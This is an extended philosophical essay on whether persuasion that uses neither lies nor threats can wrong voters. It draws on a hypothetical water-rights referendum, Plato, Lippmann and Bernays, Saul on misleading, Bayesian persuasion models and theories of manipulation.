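# Persuasion without lies or threats as a source of harm in democratic decisions

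## The argument about influence without lies or threats

A political campaign can lead the public into a decision that harms it badly without lying to or threatening anyone. It is then hard to say what, if anything, the campaigner did wrong. According to one argument, she did nothing wrong, because the usual objections to political persuasion concern deception and coercion, and she is guilty of neither. The worry behind this argument is at least as old as Plato. Writers on propaganda and public relations took it up in the twentieth century, and researchers who study persuasive AI systems have recently had to define the same terms again.

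### The referendum case

Suppose a country holds a referendum on who controls its water. An elected authority now sets the price of drinking water and decides which districts get less water in a drought. The proposal would amend the constitution to transfer both powers permanently to a private company, the manager, with no clause for taking them back.

The Yes side relies mainly on one campaigner, who works for the manager and tells every audience so. Everything she says is true, and she answers direct questions honestly. She doesn't threaten or bribe anyone. She is funny and warm, she remembers people's names, and over eight months she speaks in nearly every town without seeming to tire. Engineers have published reports warning that the manager's plan would overdraw the country's main aquifer. She never disputes them, but she talks mostly about the leaking pipes and slow repairs, which everyone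 is sick of.

The Yes side wins with 54 per cent in an honest count. Twelve years later the aquifer has collapsed, as the engineers feared, and the poorest districts go without running water for weeks every summer. Voters cannot take the powers back, and the aquifer will never refill.

### The terms

The campaigner used *influence*, the broadest of these terms, which covers any way of changing what someone believes, wants or does. *Lying* is asserting something one believes to be false so that others will believe it. She would have lied if she had promised lower bills while expecting higher ones. *Deception* is intentionally causing a false belief, and it is broader than lying because true statements can also deceive. She would have deceived her listeners without lying if she had read out the bills of the one town where prices had fallen so that they would conclude prices had fallen everywhere.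 *Coercion* is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative, such as a warning that villages voting No will lose their supply.

*Persuasion* is influence that works through a person's own thinking or feeling rather than through force or threat. Writers draw its boundary in different places. Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, tie it to having reasons. They argue that advertising can influence people who do not notice it but cannot persuade them without their knowledge. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which requires that the persuader intend to change a mind, succeed, and leave the other person "some measure of freedom". *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites a definition that excludes deception and coercion. The choice of definition affects which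 objections are possible. If persuasion is whatever changes minds without deceiving or coercing, then a campaign that does neither is persuasion by definition, and a critic who has already agreed that persuasion is always acceptable cannot object to it.

*Rational persuasion* is persuasion by reasons and evidence that the audience can inspect and reject. McKenna uses a stricter definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On their account, A rationally persuades B when A brings B to an attitude only by giving B reasons for it, B adopts the attitude because B recognises some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. The referendum campaigner gave plenty of reasons, but she did not persuade people only by giving reasons, because they also voted Yes because they liked her. The influence she had through being liked is *seductive persuasion*, which works through charm, attraction, flattery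 or an appealing vision, without false statements or threats.

The charmed voters may not be irrational, because people can respond rationally to persuasion that doesn't rely on stated reasons. McKenna describes a film of factory farming with almost no narration and no stated argument. Viewers still get reasons from the film, and a viewer who changes her mind because of it responds as rationally as someone who has read a list of premises. Similarly, a voter might reasonably read the campaigner's stamina as a sign that she believes in the plan.

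*Manipulation* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that the word usually describes influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and usually implies disapproval. It opens with ten tactics a man might try on a woman after reasons have failed to persuade her, starting with charming her into wanting to please him and including guilt trips and emotional blackmail. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common, and whether the referendum case involves manipulation depends on the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but notes that researchers dispute where the line falls. Under that description, it counts in a campaigner's favor that she announces her employer and her aim at every meeting.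 *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which concerns how to test AI models, defines manipulation in terms of deliberately circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason. Her openness does not settle the matter by that standard, because a person can openly set out to charm people into setting aside their doubts.

The remaining terms concern the voters and the result. *Autonomy* is governing one's life by beliefs and values that are one's own, though theories differ on what makes a belief or value one's own. A man who had never thought about water policy before the campaigner came to town now holds firm views on it, and he would defend them as his own even though she led him to them. *Valid consent* is agreement that changes what others may do, as a patient's agreement permits a surgeon to cut. Force, deception or incapacity can make it invalid. The Yes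 vote is supposed to permit the manager to set prices that it could not have set before. *Legitimacy* is the standing that gives a collective decision a claim to respect, even from people who opposed it. Robert Paul Wolff goes further and equates legitimate authority with the right to rule. In either sense, the 46 per cent who voted No would have to recognise a legitimate result.

### The argument in five steps

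1. A public can do grave harm by a decision that its members freely make.
2. Someone can move opinion to such a decision without lies or threats.
3. The ordinary objections to influence are that it deceives or coerces.
4. So influence without lies or threats escapes the ordinary objections.
5. If the consent it wins is valid, the decision is legitimate and nobody has suffered a wrong.

This numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. Different writers have stated parts of it over more than two thousand years, but no earlier statement of the whole has been found.

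The step about harm is the least open to dispute. A mistaken vote differs from a private mistake mainly in whom it harms, since people who voted No drink from the same aquifer, as do children who had no vote. The claim that true statements and charm can win a majority is empirical, and the case stipulates it without proving it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the ordinary objections to influence are deception and coercion. Burnell and Reeve collect evidence that people do think this way. They observe that most people find peaceful persuasion by pickets unobjectionable, unlike intimidation. They cite Bernard Crick, who held that politics is the use of persuasion in place of coercion or force, and Robert Dahl, who held that leaders in what he called polyarchies rely more on persuasion and less on coercion than leaders in "hegemonies" do. But Burnell and Reeve also note that most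 people are outraged to discover that somebody has manipulated them. If so, manipulation is an ordinary objection too, and the premise omits it.

A defender can repair the omission by holding that all objectionable manipulation is deception or coercion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a closely related dispute, in which some philosophers class deception as a kind of manipulation and others class manipulation as a kind of deception. The repair works if manipulation is always a kind of deception. If deception is only one kind of manipulation, some manipulative campaigns may deceive nobody, and the referendum campaign may be one of them. Burnell and Reeve warn more generally that theorists of power tend to treat persuasion as whatever remains once they have described coercion and manipulation, and that people ought to be suspicious of a leftover category that everybody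 praises.

The argument also slips between the second step and the fourth. The second step concerns lies, while the objection in the third concerns deception, which doesn't require a lie. By talking about pipes and never about the aquifer, the campaigner may have left many voters believing that the plan carried no serious risk. If she meant them to believe that, she deceived them, and the objection to deception applies. McKenna gives the example of a historian who selects only the facts that flatter a favoured figure and presents them soberly, as if laying out the evidence. McKenna writes that the historian may even count as engaging in rational persuasion, but is clearly being manipulative and perhaps deceptive.

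So the argument covers a cleaner campaign than the phrase "without lies or threats" suggests. The voters have heard about the engineers' reports, and the campaigner has given them no false beliefs. They still vote Yes, because they like her and the future she describes. An objector has to answer this version, which is much harder to answer than one in which the voters are misled.

The fifth step is conditional, so its conclusion depends on the consent being valid. It also infers legitimacy from consent, and the absence of any wrong from legitimacy. The first inference needs defending because the No voters did not consent; if the result binds them, it does so through majority rule. The second needs defending because legitimacy concerns whether citizens must put up with the result, and a decision might be legitimate even though the campaigner treated some of the people she won over in a way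 they could fairly resent.

Critics can attack different steps of the argument. One reply is to broaden the definition of manipulation to include charm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against broadening it too far, because anyone who counts every influence except coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and then condemns all manipulation absolutely, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the counterexample of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may tell viewers nothing new but do not clearly manipulate them. A critic may instead deny that the voters' consent was valid, or object to the unequal power between the manager, who could afford a gifted speaker for eight months, and the engineers, who could afford a report. Someone who doubts the power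 of campaigns can deny that such persuasion works on the scale the case supposes, in which case the argument would still stand but would apply to few real situations. Finally, a critic can accept the conclusion and say that the country suffered a disaster in which nobody wronged anybody.

That last reply assumes that harm alone cannot make persuasion wrong, and some writers reject this assumption. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, even rational persuasion may be impermissible because it is harmful, although it respects the person's autonomy. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes the process of persuasion, which is usually considered permissible when it is rational, from the outcome, which can be harmful when the audience lacks important information. If a harmful outcome can count against the persuader as well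 as the decision, the third step is false as stated, and showing this requires no new theory of manipulation. The objector would still have to explain how much harm a persuader must foresee for the persuasion to be wrong, since many honest advocates turn out to have backed a bad policy.

### Older sources of the worry

In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the famous rhetoric teacher of that name tells Socrates that rhetoric is the power to persuade judges, councillors and the assembly, and that whoever has it can make a doctor his slave. He says he has often talked patients into surgery after their own doctors had failed to, and that an orator competing with a doctor before an assembly for the post of physician would win. Socrates gets him to concede that rhetoric in courts and assemblies produces belief without knowledge, and adds that nobody could teach a crowd such large matters in a short time.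 This complaint applies even when nobody lies. Persuasion helps the patient, who comes to believe something true, but it leaves the assembly without anyone to treat its sick. Gorgias argues that rhetoric is like boxing, and that if a trained boxer hits his father, the boxer is to blame and not his trainer. This is a fair defence of teachers, but it gives no test for telling when a speaker has misused the skill.

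The historical Gorgias makes a more radical claim in the *Encomium on Helen*, his defence of Helen of Troy. He says that persuasion by speech is equivalent to abduction by force, so if someone talked Helen into leaving home, the persuader did wrong and she did not. He compares the effect of words on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. The speech is poor evidence of a considered theory. Kathleen Freeman, who summarised it in English in 1948, marks the key passage as corrupt, and Gorgias himself calls the piece an amusement and does not separate persuasion from deceit. Taken at face value, the claim would defeat the argument, because persuading people would wrong them much as kidnapping does. But the claim is hard to accept, because it would also mean that the Yes voters bore no responsibility for the aquifer and that voters persuaded into a good decision deserved no credit for it.

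The modern vocabulary comes from the years after the First World War. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of "the manufacture of consent" and described how officials do this. He argued that every official is to some degree a censor, because each controls some access to the facts and decides which ones the public will learn and in what setting. His wartime examples include authorities in England, America and Germany who spread the publication of a big battle's losses over long periods so that nobody would form a single impression of the total. Lippmann also described the conditions that give a leader a free hand, all of which the water referendum meets: the results are distant, hidden or postponed, and, above all, agreeing is a pleasure in itself.

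Lippmann did not wholly condemn the practice, because he thought rallying people around symbols is sometimes the only quick way to get a critical thing done. His more basic objection was to democrats who cared about where power comes from and neglected how its holders use it. That objection bears on the fifth step, where the manager's power comes from a valid vote and that is supposed to settle everything. Lippmann's remedy was to keep a plain record of what officials do and measure the results.

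In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Edward Bernays, who had helped to found the profession of public relations, called the engineering of consent "the very essence of the democratic process", an exercise of the freedom to persuade and suggest. His method starts with research into what a public already believes and which conscious and subconscious motives move it. The campaigner then uses that research to choose themes, works through the leaders of existing groups, creates events that newspapers will report, and times everything for effect. Bernays wanted the consent engineer "powerfully equipped with facts, with truths, with evidence" before any public appearance. The campaigner in the referendum could have followed this method step by step.

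Bernays saw the danger too, and wrote that demagogues can use the techniques as successfully as anyone else. He asked members of his profession to turn down clients they considered antisocial, but that safeguard depends on the judgement of the person taking the fee. He also trusted that only those whose actions warrant good will can keep it in the long run, although the undeserving may hold it "long enough to do a lot of damage". That is some comfort in most campaigns, because voters who have made a mistake can change their minds at the next election, and they can use Lippmann's records and measurements to judge when they should. After a permanent transfer of power, voters can still change their minds about the manager, but they can no longer act on that change.

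## Moving opinion with true information only

The second step of the argument is that someone can move opinion to a harmful decision without lies or threats. This is easy to believe if the speaker is allowed to mislead people with true statements. Philosophers disagree about whether that is any better than lying. Economists have used simple mathematics to show something less obvious, that a speaker can move a decision her way even when her audience believes nothing false and knows exactly what she is after.

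### Misleading people with the truth

When President Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," the statement was true if the relationship had already ended, but it misled anyone who took it to mean there had never been one. The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses the remark to separate lying from misleading. According to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she holds that a speaker lies when she says something she believes to be false while vouching for its truth (slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony don't count). Someone who misleads without lying says something she believes to be true and leaves the hearer to draw a false conclusion. Saul's definition of lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, so a frightened witness who denies seeing a murder is lying even if everyone knows a security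 camera filmed him there and he expects nobody to believe him.

In *Just go ahead and lie*, Saul argues that, other things being equal, misleading is no better than lying, and that someone who feels she has to deceive might as well lie. Most people feel that misleading is less bad. In a much-discussed case, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he died soon afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie, so many people think the doctor should say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true. Either way, the woman ends up with the same false belief, and the doctor intends her to have it. Saul explains the ordinary intuition as a confusion between judging what people do and judging what sort of people they are. She allows exceptions for special settings, and Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is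 Said*, another review of her book, mentions the witness box as one.

One defence of the ordinary view comes from Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, on which the liar is fully responsible for the hearer's false belief but the misleader is only partly responsible, because the hearer drew the inference herself as a rational and autonomous person. Saul replies by comparing two victims of mugging, one who kept to safe streets and one who wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. The second victim helped to bring the mugging about, but the mugger is no less to blame. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the comparison unsettling, because a person can be mugged without doing anything, whereas nobody can be misled without forming a belief. That difference is real, but it seems to matter less when the speaker chose her words because she expected the hearer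 to draw that inference.

Others disagree about whether lying or misleading is worse. Webber (2023) reports Clea Rees's argument that misleading is generally worse because it exploits a hearer's trust in both what a speaker asserts and what she implies, while lying exploits only one of these kinds of trust. Webber himself thinks we should generally treat lying as worse. One reason to agree with him in politics is that voters can protect themselves from a speaker who misleads but never lies by asking her a direct question. But this dispute is about degree, since Saul and Webber both class misleading as a form of deception.

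Some uses of the truth that leave a false impression are deception, but not all are. As an example of deception, suppose a developer wants a town to approve a toll bridge, and the town's engineers have accepted her design for the foundations but rejected the one for the deck. When someone asks whether the engineers approve of the bridge, she answers that they have approved the foundations. Her listeners will assume that she would have mentioned any problem with the rest, so her answer falsely implies that the engineers approve of the whole bridge. This is the same kind of deception as the doctor's true answer.

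Now suppose that nobody asks and she never mentions the deck. Her silence is deceptive if she means for people to go on believing that the engineers found no fault. Omitting a fact isn't deceptive in itself, since any ten-minute speech leaves out almost everything. But two developers could give the same speech, one to deceive and one to save time, and the audience could not tell them apart.

Selecting facts to create a false belief is deception too, as when a campaigner reads out the bills of the one town where prices fell. It stops being deceptive if the speaker is open about how she chose the facts. If the developer describes only the three of her firm's ten earlier bridges that opened on time, but introduces them as her three best projects, her listeners can allow for the selection.

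*Framing* is the least likely of these to deceive. A toll of £2 a day sounds smaller than £500 a year to someone who crosses on 250 days, but anyone who does the multiplication will have the same belief about the cost. The daily figure may still make the cost weigh less in the decision, but if that is objectionable, it is for some reason other than deception. Framing becomes deceptive when the speaker designs a presentation to give a false picture. One of the real examples in Saul (2023) is a misleading graph of Covid-19 rates in Georgia's counties.

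### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker can have considerable power over a decision even if she implies nothing false and hides nothing. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who wants a receiver to take some action. Both start with the same estimate of the facts. The sender chooses what to investigate, the receiver sees her choice, and she must truthfully report whatever she finds. The receiver knows that she designed the investigation to suit herself, and he revises his estimate by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

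Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers can be applied to a public measure. Suppose a promoter wants an official to approve a measure whether or not it is good. The measure has a 0.3 probability of being good and is otherwise harmful. The official cares equally about approving good measures and rejecting harmful ones, so she approves if the probability that the measure is good is at least 0.5.

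If the promoter investigates nothing, the official's estimate of the probability that the measure is good stays at 0.3, and the official rejects it. If the promoter commissions a test that always reveals the truth, the official approves 30 per cent of the time. The promoter does best with a less accurate test that passes every good measure and three in seven of the harmful ones. A short pilot scheme might work like this if some harms take longer to appear than the pilot lasts.

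Out of 100 such measures, 30 are good and 70 are harmful. All 30 good ones and 30 of the harmful ones pass the test, and the other 40 fail. When the official learns that a measure has passed, she correctly works out that it has a 30 in 60 chance of being good, which is exactly 0.5, and she approves it. She therefore approves 60 per cent of measures, although she knows that 70 per cent are harmful.

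| What the official learns | Approved, out of 100 | Harmful measures approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The result of the promoter's best test | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| The truth about every measure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

No truthful test can get more than 60 per cent of measures approved. A test can raise or lower the official's belief, but by Bayes' rule the average belief across its results must equal the starting probability of 0.3. Under the best test, the official ends at 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in 40 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The official approves only at a belief of 0.5 or more, so an approval rate above 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 would push the average above 0.3. The best test reaches this limit because measures that fail are certainly harmful and measures that pass leave the official only just willing to approve.

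The promoter gains because the official was going to reject the measure anyway, so bad news leaves her no worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, outside some special cases, a sender can gain whenever the receiver would not already do what she wants and a small change in the receiver's beliefs would not change the receiver's action. Their example is a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car isn't for them, which makes him more credible to the rest.

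Nobody in this example believes anything false. The official correctly believes that a measure that passes the test has an even chance of being good, and she knows who designed the test and why. Even so, she approves 30 harmful measures that she would have rejected if the promoter had done nothing. So the second step of the argument holds, at least in theory, even for a speaker who misleads nobody.

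But the official loses nothing on average. She makes 70 correct decisions out of 100 with or without the test, because the 30 harmful measures she approves are balanced by 30 good ones she would otherwise have turned down. A single rational receiver never does worse on average, because she can always ignore the result and will act on it only if she expects to do at least as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real-world receivers are systematically harmed by persuasion, they may not be fully rational.

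That is limited comfort to people who live with one of the 30 harmful measures. It also assumes that the official weighs the two kinds of mistake correctly. If approval is irreversible, as it was in the water referendum, she may want to be 90 per cent sure before she approves. The promoter's best approval rate then falls to 0.3/0.9, or one in three, and only about three harmful measures get through for every hundred proposed. An official who demands more certainty gets a better test. If she ignores the interests of people who cannot vote, she will demand too little certainty, and the guarantee that she won't lose on average doesn't protect them.

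Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender reports every result. Real persuaders may not, but Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the law or public scrutiny sometimes forces them to. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and major medical journals will not consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The outcomes are also the same if the sender can stay silent but cannot make claims that the evidence doesn't support, as long as the receiver knows what test she ran, because a rational receiver treats silence as a bad sign. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, if the receiver is rational, a sender who cannot bind herself to honest reporting never gains more than one who can. A campaigner who hides bad results therefore benefits only if her audience fails to allow for what she might be hiding.

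### Several voters with different interests

Although a single rational receiver does not lose on average, a group of rational voters can. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a proposal before a vote. As before, the voters see the test's design and result, and the politician wants the proposal to pass whether or not it is good for them.

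Suppose three districts, North, South and Coast, each have one vote on a new reservoir, which needs two votes to pass. If it is built, one district will gain 14 and the other two will lose 10 each. Nobody knows which district will gain, and all three are equally likely. If it is rejected, every district gets zero. With no further information, each district expects (14 − 10 − 10)/3 = −2 from the reservoir, so all three vote No. If a study revealed which district would gain, the other two would still vote No.

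The politician commissions a study that will truthfully identify one of the two losing districts, chosen at random, and reveal nothing else. If it identifies Coast, North and South each have an even chance of winning and expect (14 − 10)/2 = +2, so they vote Yes and the reservoir passes. The same happens whichever district the study identifies. Before the study, each district has a two in three chance of joining a majority that expects to gain 2 and a one in three chance of being identified as a loser and losing 10. That averages −2, so the study makes all three worse off in expectation than they would be without it. Alonso and Câmara's example has the same structure, with a gain of 1.1 and losses of 1.

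All three districts could understand this in advance and act rationally, yet still be unable to prevent the group's loss. They might agree to vote No whatever the study found, but once it had identified Coast, North and South would both want to break the agreement. Alonso and Câmara discuss a similar case, in which voters promise to reject a proposal unless the politician tests it fully. They point out that the majority will break this promise when a fairly informative test favours the proposal.

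Their general result is that under simple majority rule the politician's test never makes a majority of voters better off than no test would, and can make a majority worse off. If the test did benefit a winning majority, she would have persuaded them more than she needed to, and could make the test less informative, pass the proposal more often and still keep their votes. The voters end up worse off when she has to win over different majorities with different test results, as she does with the reservoir.

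This can happen even if the voters' interests are fairly close. Alonso and Câmara describe voters who agree on which outcomes are good and which are bad, and would vote the same way if they knew the truth, but disagree about how bad the bad outcomes are. The politician can then use one result to reassure some voters about the risk they mind most and a different result to reassure others. She may not need a study if she can choose anyone to endorse the proposal. She can do equally well by picking someone who is less keen on it than she is but keener than the voters, and who then tells a particular group that they should approve.

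A unanimity rule removes the problem, because the politician has to convince everyone at once and no voter loses on average from her test. When voters would reject the proposal without a test, a majority of them would therefore do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority. All of them would if they also rank the possible outcomes in the same order and would agree if they knew the truth. The politician has to supply better information to win every vote. The drawback of unanimity is that voters who disagree more deeply may reject proposals that most of them would have been right to accept.

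In the model, the politician is the only source of information, and voters cannot make their own inquiries or discuss the matter before they vote. Campaigns rarely have that much control over what a whole country knows, though they may come closer on a technical subject where one organisation holds most of the data.

### Genuine studies, selectively shared

Kamenica and Gentzkow also apply their theory to a lobbyist who can commission studies to influence a rational politician. In their example, the lobbyist pays for a study that reveals everything if his interests are close enough to the politician's, and otherwise pays for none. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest one possible explanation, which is that the intended audience may not be fully rational.

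Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model an audience that draws the right conclusion from each study it sees but never asks why it is seeing that study. In their historical case, the heads of six major American tobacco companies agreed in December 1953 to answer the evidence that smoking causes cancer with science of their own. The research committee they set up sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954, emphasising research that favoured tobacco and questioning the rest. Historians can document this strategy, but they cannot easily show how much difference it made, because smoking was also part of the culture and the companies gave money to politicians. A simulation can compare the same world with and without the propagandist.

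In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as two medical treatments. Action A is known to work half the time. Action B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence in B, and those who think B is better test it a fixed number of times each round. They share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers begin sceptical of B and run no tests, but they listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and shows the policy makers only those that make A look better. He doesn't fabricate results or influence the scientists.

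Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists reached the truth. Without a propagandist, the policy makers also held accurate beliefs over a wide range of settings. With one, they often became almost certain that A was better, even though the scientists had become almost certain that it was worse.

He can do this because chance produces plenty of genuine studies that point the wrong way. Suppose B works 55 per cent of the time and each study has ten trials. About 26 per cent of studies will show fewer than five successes, so with twenty scientists testing B, the propagandist has about five such studies to pass on in every round. It follows from Weatherall and colleagues' assumptions, though they don't report the figure, that a policy maker would have to listen to about sixteen of the twenty scientists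 before the evidence moved her towards the truth on average. If she recognised studies the propagandist sent her again and counted each only once, about nine would be enough.

Larger studies are the best protection. With 100 trials each, about 13 per cent of studies would wrongly favour A, and with 1,000 trials fewer than one in a thousand would. The propagandist also has fewer misleading results to share if B is much better than A. Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help, because a policy maker who still listens to the same few colleagues hears no more from them, while the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from. A long scientific debate can also be harmful, because it gives a propagandist who is winning more time, although earlier work with similar models found that slow agreement often helps scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer.

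Weatherall and colleagues then let the propagandist run his own honest studies and publish only the ones he likes. He does best by making them as small as possible. If he has the money for 1,000 trials, a single study using all of them will almost certainly favour B and leave him nothing to publish, but 1,000 studies of one trial each will let him publish about 450 failures and no successes. Passing on other people's results is often more effective, costs less and is harder to detect. A company can also support sound research that happens to be useful to it. The tobacco industry funded Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos, which correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer and so gave the industry a cause other than cigarettes to talk about.

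People who don't mean to mislead can have a milder version of the same effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source and reports one result for each side every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but usually much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. This balanced reporting never did better than reporting two results at random. Saul calls a false claim a "negligent falsehood" when the person passing it on should have checked it, and she says journalists can be guilty of this. The journalist in the model makes no false claims, but could be careless in a similar way about which true results to report.

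So the propagandist is deceiving the policy makers if he knows that B is better, even though every study he sends them is genuine. If he sincerely believes in A, he isn't deceiving anyone, but the policy makers end up just as wrong. The objection to deception would therefore apply to some selective campaigns but not to others that do the same damage.

How well the model describes real audiences depends on whether they correct for selection. If B were the worse action and worked only 45 per cent of the time, about ten of the twenty studies would show fewer than five successes. A policy maker who knew that there were twenty studies, and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable one, would therefore take receiving only five as evidence for B. But she would need to know how many studies exist and who is selecting them, and propagandists often present themselves as independent scientists,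 or really are scientists. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers consult more scientists, look for sources whose results are statistically odd, or adjust for the chance that someone has filtered the evidence. They add that some seemingly sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

### Rival persuaders

All of these models have one persuader, but real campaigns usually have opponents. Suppose an opponent of the promoter's measure can also order tests. After the measure passes the promoter's test, the official is exactly on the line between approving and rejecting, so almost any further bad news will change her mind. The opponent orders a test likely to produce some. The promoter can respond only with a more accurate test of her own, and neither has a reason to stop while there is anything left to find out that would help her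 side. The reservoir scheme is even easier to defeat. If an opponent could find out which district would gain, she would only have to publish the answer, and the other two would vote No.

This reply depends on what the opponent can do. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition between senders can increase or reduce the information they reveal. They identify the condition under which rivals, whatever their aims, never reveal less than they would by colluding. Roughly, each sender must be able to add any information that could be revealed, whatever the others have already disclosed. An opponent who has no access to the site, or no money for a second pilot, doesn't meet this condition. Nor do rivals who can each run only their own study and can't build on the other side's.

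Some results are more encouraging, but their settings are closer to a market than to a referendum. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender has a proposal and tries to get the receiver to choose it by disclosing information about its quality. The senders disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit as that number goes to infinity. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a receiver chooses one sender to deal with after the senders have committed to what they will reveal. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information. Voters in a referendum usually have one proposal and two campaigns, and cannot choose to deal with someone else.

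Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the theory predicts. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* compared games with one sender to games in which two rivals took turns revealing information publicly. Single senders used a noisy test, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and receivers followed its recommendations. Two rivals together revealed more than a single sender did. Both rivals could take part in every game, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one side can afford to.

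A rival could also undo selective sharing. If twenty studies each test an action ten times, and the action works 55 per cent of the time, about ten studies will show more than five successes, five will show fewer, and five will show exactly five. If one campaign sends voters every favourable study and the other sends every unfavourable one, voters will see ten against five and can draw the right conclusion. A journalist who reports one study from each side will make the evidence look evenly split. If only the campaign with the unfavourable studies can afford to reach voters, they will see only those five.

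## What manipulation is, and whether it needs deception

A child who whines until his father buys him ice cream hasn't lied to or threatened anyone, but many people would say that he has manipulated his father. If they are right, manipulation is an ordinary objection to influence even where there is no deception or coercion, and the third step of the argument is false as it stands. The example doesn't show that the water campaigner manipulated anyone, because her method was different. To show that, a critic needs a theory of manipulation that covers her conduct but excludes most of the influence that nobody minds.

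In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, last revised in March 2026, the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts most theories of manipulation into three families. Some philosophers think that manipulators bypass a person's reasoning, some that they trick people, and some that they pressure them. Noggle defends a theory of his own, so he has a stake in the dispute he describes.

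Six cases help compare the theories. A dinner guest is such good company that his host agrees to lend him her van. A mother sighs that she'll be fine on her own at Christmas until her son cancels his holiday. A cigarette packet carries a photograph of a diseased lung that gives smokers no new information. A man wears a suit to a job interview and never wears one again. A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, rather than that 10 per cent die. The sixth case is the referendum campaigner, in the version where voters know about the engineers' reports and she has given them no false beliefs. Most people would probably call the mother manipulative but not the health warning or the suit, and would disagree about the rest.

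Allen Wood recommends defining manipulation by facts about the influence and arguing about its morality afterwards, and most philosophers share his preference. If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, nobody could say whether the campaigner manipulated the voters without first deciding whether she wronged them.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

If manipulators literally bypassed reason, manipulation would work like the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without thinking. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well, and everyday manipulation is nothing like it. The son who cancels his holiday has probably thought about it for days. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that none of the ten tactics on its opening list, from charm to emotional blackmail, would count as manipulation if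 bypassing reason were taken literally.

A more popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. The political theorist Alan Ware gave four conditions in 1981. The manipulator changes what someone chooses or values, or her reasons for choosing it. He does this by limiting her alternatives or "structuring" them, for example by withholding information. She doesn't know or doesn't understand how he is affecting her choice. And he is someone we would normally hold responsible for the results. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation more briefly as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the surgeon, whose patient doesn't notice that he would have hesitated if the surgeon had given the same figure the other way. It also allows for manipulation without deception, because the figure is true and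 the patient needn't draw any false conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen (2024) adopt this definition in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. They treat manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. In their view, a person who is rationally persuaded understands how and why she changed her mind, whereas a person who was manipulated looks back, can't make sense of her own motives and feels "played". They concede that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as a borderline case.

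The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble explaining nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which nobody could fail to notice. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield answer that the manipulator hides his intentions. That is true of Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while he destroys him, but a whining child's intentions are obvious. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes the same objection with the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American election, in which a small girl counts the petals she picks off a daisy just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as manipulation, yet every viewer could tell that its makers wanted them to vote against Barry Goldwater.

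The campaigner does well on both versions, because she is open about her employer and her aim. Some voters may not realise how much their liking for her affected their vote, but they could find out fairly easily by asking whether they would still have voted Yes if the speaker had been duller.

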